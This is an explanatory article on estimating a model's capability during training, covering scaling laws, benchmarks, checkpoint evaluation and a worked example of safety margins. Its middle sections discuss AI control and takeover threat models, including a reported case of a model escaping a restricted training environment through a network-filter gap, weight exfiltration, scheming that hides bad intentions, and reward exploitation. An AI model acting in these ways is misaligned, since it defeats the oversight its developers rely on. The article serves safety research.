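# Estimating a model's capability during training: measurement error, overtraining and sudden jumps

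## What is estimated, and at which points of training

Capability estimation means judging what an AI system can do, or will be able to do, before its training is complete. A developer chooses the computing power, data and method of a training run, but not the individual abilities that result. Skills such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure emerge from the same general process, and the developer discovers them by testing. Mistakes in the estimate matter for safety because developers try out safeguards, such as monitoring software and access restrictions, on the models they already have. A model that is too weak barely tests those safeguards, and one that is much stronger than expected may defeat them before anyone has tested them.

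The estimate is of a system's capability level, meaning what it can do when competent people prompt it, tune it and give it tools. Test scores are sometimes poor evidence of that level.

### A training run from budget to release

Most developers of leading models publish little about their training runs. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, documenting six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team released them with training logs and 380 intermediate versions. The largest model has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which about 23 billion are used to process any one token (a word or part of a word). It trails the leading closed models on most tests in the team's own comparison, but its training run went through the stages that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,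 2026) describes for general-purpose AI, so it can serve as the running example.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per active parameter per token. The 375-billion-parameter model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, which works out at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so the team used small experiments to make its main choices beforehand.

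In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of data. The average error of those predictions is the loss, or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and it is best measured on text held out of training. At leading developers, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers can measure a model partway through its run only because the training software saves copies of it, called checkpoints. In the K2 run, the software saved one about every 250 steps (some 8 billion tokens) so that training could resume after a fault, and the team usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

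Loss is a convenient measure of progress, but only on a fixed body of text. The K2 Team changed its data mix nearly halfway through pretraining. Training loss averaged 0.88 just before the change and 0.98 at the end of pretraining, 240,000 steps later. This rise does not show that the model got worse, because losses on different text are not comparable.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully selected material. In the K2 run, this stage covered about 1.9 trillion tokens and added longer documents and records of work by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. For post-training, the next stage, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a reward. The team trained five copies of the model separately, one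 each for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

A developer next combines the model with other software, such as content filters, web access and programs that let it plan and act. The developer's own staff may use the resulting system for some time before outsiders can, and a few of the gravest risks can arise before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of large developers, lists autonomous and deceptive capabilities among those that could cause harm before deployment. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that training and internal use of a powerful misaligned model could alone lead to a loss of control. If they are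 right, estimating capability only once the system is finished is too late for some purposes.

### Benchmarks, elicitation and thresholds

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks scored in a fixed way. The K2 Team ran several after each of its four stages of mid-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the large model scored 70.7%, then 78.0%, 78.1% and 84.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, it went from 89.1% to 89.5% over the same period. An estimate based on MMLU alone would have shown almost none of the large gain seen on GPQA Diamond. MMLU scores had little room left to rise, which is a common reason for benchmarks to disagree in this way.

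Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws in one test, and 71% after other researchers gave it better surrounding software. Safety training can also hide abilities, since a model that refuses a dangerous question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals purely for assessment.

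Eliciting the abilities of an unfinished model is harder still. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not follow instructions or use tools at all, regardless of what it has learned. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, found that the usual low-compute measures on such models did not correlate reliably with results after post-training. Instead, they gave each candidate the same short round of fine-tuning and tested the resulting models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes another method for measuring agentic ability before post-training. The paper applies it to nine checkpoints from five stages of one run, using real software repairs as the tasks.

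A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually define it by the harm a model could enable, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a biological weapon. Someone must then decide what test result would count as reaching the threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum considers one of the hardest parts of the work. Suppose a developer had promised tighter security once a model could complete half of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. The large K2 model scored 37.8% after mid-training and 70.2% on release, so it would have reached that threshold during post-training.

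### Forecast, checkpoint measurement, final measurement

People speak of "estimating capability" for three activities that differ in what they observe and in how they go wrong.

A forecast estimates a model's capability before the model is trained. The evidence comes from smaller models, usually through a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss or scores to compute, model size or data. The K2 Team used a forecast to choose its training data. For each of three candidate mixes, it trained 33 small models, fitted the trend, and extended it to models about 20 times larger than any in the fit, trained on about 340 times as many tokens. The mix rich in instruction-style examples had scored best among trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, but the forecast ranked it last at 31 billion. The team based its production data on the mix predicted to do best, so the predicted order remains untested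 at full size. Forecast error is the difference between the prediction and the trained model's actual performance. It can arise because the trend bends, because an ability has no counterpart in small models, or because the plan changes halfway through the run.

A checkpoint measurement is different because the model already exists and can be tested. The score still has sampling error, because evaluators use a limited number of questions and a model does not answer the same way every time. It also has test error, because the questions may be faulty, the scoring may reject good answers, or the tasks may poorly represent the ability of interest. Partway through mid-training of one of the smaller K2 models, scores at one checkpoint fell by about 28 percentage points on one benchmark and about 15 on another, with no matching change in the loss. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had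 risen above their earlier level. The model may have temporarily lost some ability, or it may only have answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. Either way, a developer who had tested only that checkpoint would have badly underrated the model.

The final measurement covers the finished system, including its tools and surrounding software. Sampling and test error remain, but the characteristic danger is weak elicitation, which makes the system look less capable than it is. Success on a fair test establishes that a system has an ability, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. Even without proof, many failed attempts by skilled testers can make a hidden ability less likely, though how much less is hard to say. Outsiders also keep improving their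 elicitation methods after release, so the same system can look more capable months later.

Confusion is most likely when people use a checkpoint measurement as a forecast. Even if the 37.8% in the example above was accurate for the checkpoint, it was a poor guide to the released model. Some developers are exploring whether they can test a late checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measures to confirm that later changes stay small. The Frontier Model Forum says that these techniques are not yet reliable and that predicting final capabilities from early checkpoints is difficult.

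### Why a compute budget does not fix capability

Compute is a useful yardstick because a developer knows it before the run begins. Some developers therefore set a FLOP threshold below which a model skips the fuller assessments, unless it has a specialised purpose such as biology. This is sensible as a rough filter, but compute fails quite easily as an estimate of capability, as the K2 family shows.

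The dense 32-billion-parameter model in that family uses all its parameters on every token and trained on 21.9 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as the 375-billion-parameter model's. Yet after mid-training, the 375-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat it on most tests, scoring 84.9% against 83.7% on GPQA Diamond. A third model trained on the same data as the 32-billion-parameter one, used about one-seventh as many parameters per token, and finished within a few points of it.

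Effective compute is an attempt to put such differences on one scale by multiplying the operations used by a factor for better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches a given loss with a quarter of the operations, the factor is four, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁴. For the third K2 model the factor would be a little under seven. Barnett and Thiergart point out that some safety frameworks stretch the term to cover anything that makes models more capable, including improvements made after pretraining. The factor has to come from measurements of models, so multiplying by it adds measurement error to a count of operations that looked exact.

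Results also depend on how a fixed amount of compute is divided between training stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where many complete training runs were feasible. Models were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, and then trained with RL on puzzles. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The best division also depended on how success was measured. When a model had sixteen attempts at each puzzle instead of one, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Chess is a small, closed domain, but a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed one related pattern. Longer pretraining led to higher scores after RL and faster gains from it.

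Capability can also change after training ends. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems when it can spend more computation on them. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Loss does not reflect gains from computation at the time of use either. OpenAI recommends perplexity as a shared measure of progress, but acknowledges in the same post that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

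### Two meanings of "overtraining"

Engineers use "overtraining" to mean training a model on more data than is optimal for its size. The optimum is the best balance between model size and quantity of data for a fixed amount of compute. Shen and colleagues found such an optimum in chess, as others had in language. Developers overtrain on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run. The K2 model with 3.7 billion parameters was trained on nearly 6,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for the optimum is about 20.

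From here on, "overtraining" means training a model past the capability level that the available safeguards can handle. A model can be overtrained in this sense, in the engineers' sense, in both or in neither. That small K2 model is extremely overtrained by the engineers' standard but is still among the weakest of its family, while a model with an efficient balance of size and data could be far too capable for the controls around it. Overtraining in the safety sense also depends on the developer as much as on the model, since a checkpoint that one company can contain may be too capable for another with poorer monitoring.

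There are three main views on how developers can avoid training a model past the level of capability they can handle. The first is that they can forecast a large model's capability from smaller runs, accurately enough to have the right safeguards ready before training starts. The second is that they should test the model itself at short intervals during training and stop at a safe margin below that level. The third, which OpenAI puts forward in its post, is that developers should agree on common limits in advance and not train past them until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

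## The range between too weak to test safeguards and too capable to contain

All three views aim at the same kind of model, one strong enough to put the safeguards to a real test but weak enough that the developer can recover if they fail. The difficulty of producing such a model on purpose can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. A test of a safeguard is informative only if the model can seriously attempt the thing that the safeguard exists to stop.
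2. Above some higher level, a model may defeat the safeguard, and the damage may be too great for the developer to learn from the failure and try again.
3. The developer does not know exactly where either of these levels lies.
4. The developer also does not know exactly how capable its own model is, or will be at the end of the run.

A useful test therefore requires a model between the two levels, and the developer cannot be sure of having one. Training less lowers the chance that the model will be too capable to contain, but raises the chance that it will be too weak to test the safeguards.

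### The lower edge

Suppose a company monitors its network for attempts by a model to copy its parameters to an outside server. A model that cannot operate the network tools will never set off the monitor. A thousand runs without an alert are therefore almost no evidence that the monitor works, although they are good evidence that this model is harmless in this respect.

Most tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, according to *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). Their tasks are much easier than anything a model would have to do to pose a catastrophic risk. It is reassuring when a model fails such a test, but a pass shows only that the easy tasks are no longer a barrier. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in principle. In one, a model would guide an amateur all the way through a harmless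 task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Because these tests are slow and expensive, he mainly wants them as a backstop and as a standard for designing cheaper ones. A model that comes close to passing a limit eval is also worth testing safeguards on, because it could plausibly do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

Researchers often work well below that level. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* notes that much safety research uses models weaker than the best available because they are cheaper and more convenient. According to the post, convenience will probably matter less once AI systems can run the experiments themselves. Computing power could then become the bottleneck, and researchers might use models even further behind the leading ones.

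### The upper edge

The upper limit of this range depends on what the developer can handle. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the core question of a company's safety policy as which capabilities the company would be unprepared to handle and secure today. One proposed answer is a series of rising capability thresholds.

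A model can defeat one safeguard and still be far below the level in the second premise, at which a model's success would leave the developer unable to pause training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. OpenAI was still able to pause training.

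In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide AI development into two periods. In the first, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it could succeed if it tried. Developers have to make the AI safe during the first period, using methods that will still work in the second, when nobody would survive a failed test.

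Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of a plan to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Someone might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can watch him and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could solve this by fooling a model into believing it had a real chance to seize power, because a model weak enough to be fooled is not the model that matters. They add that a model that has only been told it has a deadly weapon is in a different situation from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail.

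Their argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Monitoring and access restrictions work from outside the model, so a model can be capable enough to make a serious attempt at getting past them and still fail. A useful range probably exists for these safeguards. There is no such range for directly testing whether training has given a model safe motives. If the question is how a model behaves when it could really win, a direct test needs a model that could, and such a model is by definition too capable to contain. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* and considers it the most fundamental one in controlling what AI systems want.

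In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith also describes a range with a different lower edge: a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work, but cannot yet disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. He is unsure whether developers can benefit from such a period, especially for long.

### Whether small steps avoid the problem

The main reply is that nobody has to go from the safe period to the dangerous one in a single step. An alignment researcher makes this argument at length in the online discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The researcher imagines a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so that developers only ever need to generalise from the problems they have already met to the next one. There should be noticeable gaps between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a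 top hacking team and one that matches the best-equipped state. In the analogy, Bob would work as an intern, then as a manager, and then as mayor of a real town long before anyone offered him the country.

On this view, developers would see increasingly large failures and learn which methods keep working as models improve. A model could undermine this process by hiding bad intentions, but it would have to hide them perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one generation to the next, and that developers would notice.

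Yudkowsky answers that even with gradual movement, developers must still generalise from failures that people survive to failures that they do not. Other participants object that a developer might catch scheming many times and improve its monitoring after each case, but the monitoring would still face its first real test when a model could take over. The developer might also have missed a model that behaved well only because it judged its chances of success to be poor. They also object that methods can look good on a small scale and fail on a larger one. For example, training a model lightly towards an imperfect measure of success often works, but training it hard often teaches it to exploit the measure. The researcher accepts that behaviour may get worse with scale, but expects developers to be able to see it happening.

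Evidence from weaker models also counts for less when both sides of a debate expected it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* responds to the claim that each controllable generation of AI can help to control the next. Its author had already predicted that systems below human level could oversee one another, so their success so far does little to show that anyone can oversee superhuman systems. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Newtonian mechanics, which made an enormous number of correct predictions but fails near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

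These objections do not show that nothing can be learned from earlier tests, and one critic in the discussion calls that reading a strawman. Two regimes can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. Another participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A review of the book in Lawfare treats what will happen before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open. Small steps provide more evidence about motives but never the decisive test, whereas they could allow many decisive tests of monitoring and access restrictions if the steps really are small.

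That condition is an assumption about AI progress. Google DeepMind's approach to safety includes one called "approximate continuity", which DeepMind researcher Samuel Albanie discusses in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). *Sharp Left Turn discourse* gives a version of the stepwise reply that also assumes capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, but warns that the argument could fail if AI systems began to improve themselves, especially with no human involved.

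Developers must also notice a warning and be able to act on it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong and respond properly (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also fears that if a developer held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, someone might steal it. The researcher who defends small steps similarly concedes that developers might see many failures, explain each of them away, and still end up in a very bad place.

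### A worked example

The maximum step size depends on the width of the range and the error in the developer's estimate. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose capability is measured on a single scale. A model needs at least 94 points to test the safeguards seriously, and above 100 points it may defeat them, so the useful range is 6 points wide. The developer stops training when its estimate of the model's capability reaches a chosen target. The true level differs from the estimate by a random error, which has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. The standard error is the typical size of this error. The developer accepts a 1% chance of ending above 100.

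In a normal distribution, 1% of values are more than 2.33 standard errors above the average. The target must therefore be 2.33 standard errors below 100.

**With a standard error of 2 points,** the margin is 2.33 × 2, or about 4.65 points, so the target is 95.35. That is 1.35 points, or 0.67 standard errors, above the lower edge. About 25% of values in a normal distribution are more than 0.67 standard errors below the average, so the model has a 25% chance of being too weak. With the 1% chance of overshooting, that leaves a 74% chance of landing in the range.

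**With a standard error of 4 points,** the margin is about 9.3 and the target falls to 90.7, which is below the range. The model can reach 94 only if the developer has underestimated it by at least 3.3 points, or 0.83 standard errors, and the chance of that is about 20%. Subtracting the 1% chance of going past 100 leaves about a 19% chance that the model lands in the range. Doubling the error cuts the success rate to roughly a quarter of what it was, even though the risk of overshooting is the same.

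Both results come from one formula. If W is the width of the range, s is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard errors, then

chance of landing in the range = Φ(W/s − 2.33) − 0.01

The percentage depends only on the ratio of the range's width to the measurement error. A 3-point range with an error of 1 gives the same 74% as a 6-point range with an error of 2.

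**Combining two estimates** helps if their errors are independent. Suppose the developer has a forecast with a standard error of 4 and a measurement of the model with a standard error of 2. The best average weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its error. That is 1/16 for the forecast and 1/4 for the measurement, which works out at 20% and 80%. A forecast of 98 and a measurement of 95 would therefore combine to 95.6. The standard error of the combined estimate is

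1 / √(1/16 + 1/4) = √3.2 ≈ 1.79

The margin shrinks to 4.16 points, the target rises to 95.84, and the chance of landing in the range is about 84%. Adding the forecast raises the measurement's success rate by ten percentage points, even though the forecast is nearly useless on its own.

This gain depends on the errors in the forecast and the measurement being independent. If the developer uses the same faulty benchmark for both, they may be wrong in the same direction. With these error sizes, the forecast adds nothing once the correlation between the two errors reaches 0.5.

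**Now add a jump,** a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model gains an extra 8 points after the last measurement. The developer does not know about this and keeps the target at 95.84. Without the jump, the risk of overshooting is still 1%. With it, the average outcome is 103.84, and the model ends above 100 in about 98% of cases. The total risk is

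0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 98% ≈ 5.9%

A jump with a one-in-twenty chance of happening raises the risk of overshooting from 1% to about 6%. A smaller jump of 2 points, with the same probability, would raise the risk only to about 1.5%, because most of the jump would fit inside the margin.

A developer who knew about the possible 8-point jump could bring the risk back to 1% by lowering the target to about 90.5. The model would then land in the range only about 6% of the time, mostly when the jump happened. No single target works well, because the jump is larger than the width of the range.

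| Estimate | Standard error | Target | Too weak | In range | Too capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 4 | 90.7 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Measurement only | 2 | 95.35 | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| Both combined | 1.79 | 95.84 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| Combined, with a 5% chance of an 8-point jump | 1.79 | 95.84 | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| The same, with the target lowered to restore the 1% risk | 1.79 | 90.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

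A developer whose model turns out too weak has lost time and money, but can train it further and test again. The consequences of overshooting depend on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the danger is misuse by people, a developer can discover a sudden new ability in tests after training and decide not to release the model. That works only if nobody steals the model first. It may not help against a misaligned model that acts before release, though a model that could defeat the safeguards might not try to.

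### Limits of the example

Real developers do not know where the edges of the range are. Suppose the developer in the example could have placed both edges too high or too low by the same amount, with a standard error of 2 points. Adding the variance of this error to that of the combined estimate gives a total standard error of √(3.2 + 4), or about 2.68 points. The chance of landing in the range then falls from 84% to about 45%, even with no jumps. Work on locating the edges could therefore be as valuable as work on measuring the model.

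A model can also be too weak to test the safeguards in one area and too capable for them in another. Karnofsky's sketch lists six candidate capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, spread over chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, cyber operations and AI research. If there were four areas, and the model had an independent 84% chance of landing in the right range in each, it would do so in all four only about half the time. Abilities tend to improve together, which raises the odds, but the calculation also assumes that the four ranges come at the same point in training, and they may not overlap at all.

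Even a single range may be empty, and for reasons other than the one that applies to motives. Many safety policies rely on a gap between the first warning signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap may be smaller than the developer expected, so the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. Or a third factor may produce the warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time, in which case testing more often would not give the developer any warning.

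The example covers a single run, whereas the stepwise approach needs many. If the errors are independent, a 1% risk of overshooting in each of ten successive generations gives a cumulative risk of nearly 10%. At 6% per generation, it would be about 45%. A developer that learned from each generation could lower this risk, since its estimates of the edges and of its own errors should improve.

Finally, better monitoring raises the upper edge of the range, because defeating it takes a more capable model, but it may also raise the lower edge, because testing it does too. Improving the safeguards can therefore shift the range upwards without widening it. Meanwhile, the model's capability also rises, possibly faster. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help to produce fundamental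 advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress in monitoring and safety might not keep pace. Christiano, who has a similar worry, argues in his lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

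## First view: capability can be forecast from smaller training runs

The advantage of a forecast is that developers can make it before they commit to a compute budget. The case for relying on one starts with the well-established finding that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Researchers can extend this curve from small runs to predict the loss of a large one. Predicting what a model can do from its loss is harder, and most of the recent work is about that step.

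### The power law for loss

The usual formula is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss at the end of a run that uses that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is, because nobody could predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the part of the loss that training can remove. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. E, a and b all depend on the data, the model's design and the training method.

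To see how the fit works, suppose runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP end with losses of 2.500, 2.208 and 2.001. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.292 and the second by 0.207, which is 71% as much. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 71% of the previous reduction, so b is 0.15. Subtracting the sum of all later reductions from 2.001 gives an E of 1.5. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times larger than any in the fit, should therefore end with a loss of about 1.68.

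Suppose the third run had ended at 2.011 because someone chose slightly worse settings. The same calculation gives an E of 1.60 and a forecast of 1.73. An error of 0.01 in one small run causes an error of 0.05 in the forecast.

Researchers reduce this problem by training many more than three models and letting a computer search for the constants that fit best. They also need each small model to be close to the best possible for its size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in about an hour or less on a single chip. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step changes the model. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could not see a usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256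 it was accurate.

This finding supports the case for forecasting because it suggests that some earlier failures came from poorly tuned small models. Larger models are also less sensitive to tuning. The share of settings that came within a small margin of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But the law held up well only over about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that range, estimates from different samples of runs diverged, mostly because they gave different values for the irreducible loss, as in the invented example.

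### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast. The company fitted a scaling law for loss to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, but shows this on a graph and gives no figure for the error.

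Loss on a company's code says little about what a model can do for its users, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The smaller models in that forecast had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

−average log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

On a logarithmic scale, a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so small models provide useful evidence even when they nearly always fail. They must succeed occasionally, however, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model used in it solved at least once in many attempts.

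The GPT-4 Technical Report set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose results the report plots, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples shown to the model, good bets win and bad bets lose. The test question then describes a bet whose outcome does not match its odds, such as a sensible bet that lost, so a model that has learned to go by the outcome gets it wrong. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a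 forecast that extended the earlier results would have been too low.

The GPT-4 forecasts are good evidence that a developer with a consistent training method can predict loss, and some test results, from much smaller training runs. They are weaker evidence that new abilities can be predicted, because OpenAI made its coding forecast on problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve.

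### Two steps or one

Many researchers forecast test scores in two steps. They first predict the loss from compute, as above. They then use models that already exist to work out how accuracy depends on loss, often with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

accuracy = floor + height / (1 + e^(s(L − M)))

The floor is the score from guessing, the height is how far accuracy can rise above it, M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up, and s sets the steepness of the rise. This method is useful because models of different sizes with the same loss often get similar scores, so loss can stand in for both model size and quantity of data. However, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the second step, and where the S-curve is steep, a small error in loss causes a large error in accuracy.

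The alternative is to predict accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, propose

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and the constants A and α differ for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If guessing gives 25%, for example, a score of 70% becomes 60%, because the model has covered 45 of the 75 points above chance.

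A formula of this kind has a plausible justification. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive a very similar one in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by treating a correct answer as a string of tokens. The chance of producing the whole string is the product of the chances of producing each token, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses on the tokens. If all those losses fall towards zero along the same power law, so does the negative logarithm of the success rate. The derivation is at best an approximation, because it assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than any other and that every token improves at the same rate.

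Krajewski and colleagues tested their law with 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at 5.6 points.

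In a separate comparison in the same paper, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors compounding between the steps. A poor choice of intermediate measure does not explain it, because loss and accuracy were strongly linked in their models. On ARC Challenge, another science test, one two-step version fitted the small runs better than one of the direct formulas but extrapolated worse, so a close fit to past runs is not enough to show that a forecast will be right.

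### Open-ended answers and learned predictors

Much of this evidence comes from tests where a model picks from a fixed set of answers, but many abilities that matter for safety, such as writing a working exploit, require it to write its own. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested models from Pythia, an open family that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on open-ended maths problems. They gave each model many attempts and measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

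They tried to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. They fitted three laws, one based on total compute, one on model size and data as separate variables, and one on the probability that a model gave to a written reference solution. With one attempt or a hundred, the compute law became reliable once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Its error then levelled off at about 10% of the quantity it predicts, the negative logarithm of the pass rate. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30.

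The law based on reference solutions was more stable. Its fitted constants barely changed even when Schaeffer and colleagues used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This makes it promising for long-range forecasts, although its predictions were about as accurate overall as the others'. To use it, a developer needs a good written solution to the task, which is easy to find for school maths but may not exist for a task that no model or person has completed.

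Another approach is to forecast without a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network called NeuNeu on the records of 144 open training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu uses the test scores from the first part of a new run and the losses on 256,000 individual tokens to predict later scores. The individual losses help because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things.

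On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic laws. The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them the true future loss, so they had to predict only the second step. NeuNeu also worked on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different design. It predicts a range as well as a single number, and ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. For a developer setting a safety margin, a reliable range may be more useful than a slightly better central estimate.

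But NeuNeu needed data from the first 20% of each run to predict the rest, so in practice it is partly a forecast and partly a checkpoint measurement. A developer can use it to detect that a run is heading past a limit, but not to choose the budget before training begins.

### Forecasting the result of post-training

These methods mostly predict the capabilities of pretrained models, while users and attackers deal with post-trained ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how good a model can become after post-training, given its pretraining compute. For each benchmark they estimate a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. Their data include about 5,000 existing model versions and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves.

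For safety, an upper boundary is more useful than an average, because a developer wants to know how capable skilled people could make a model. An S-shaped curve fit the boundary well when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve puts the boundary at 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. It stayed accurate for four of the six benchmarks, with the share of newer models below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary for maths kept rising because later models could achieve better results with the same pretraining compute. Pretrained models were also furthest below what post-training could achieve in maths and instruction following, while on knowledge tests they were already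 close. The forecast was therefore less dependable in areas where post-training adds the most.

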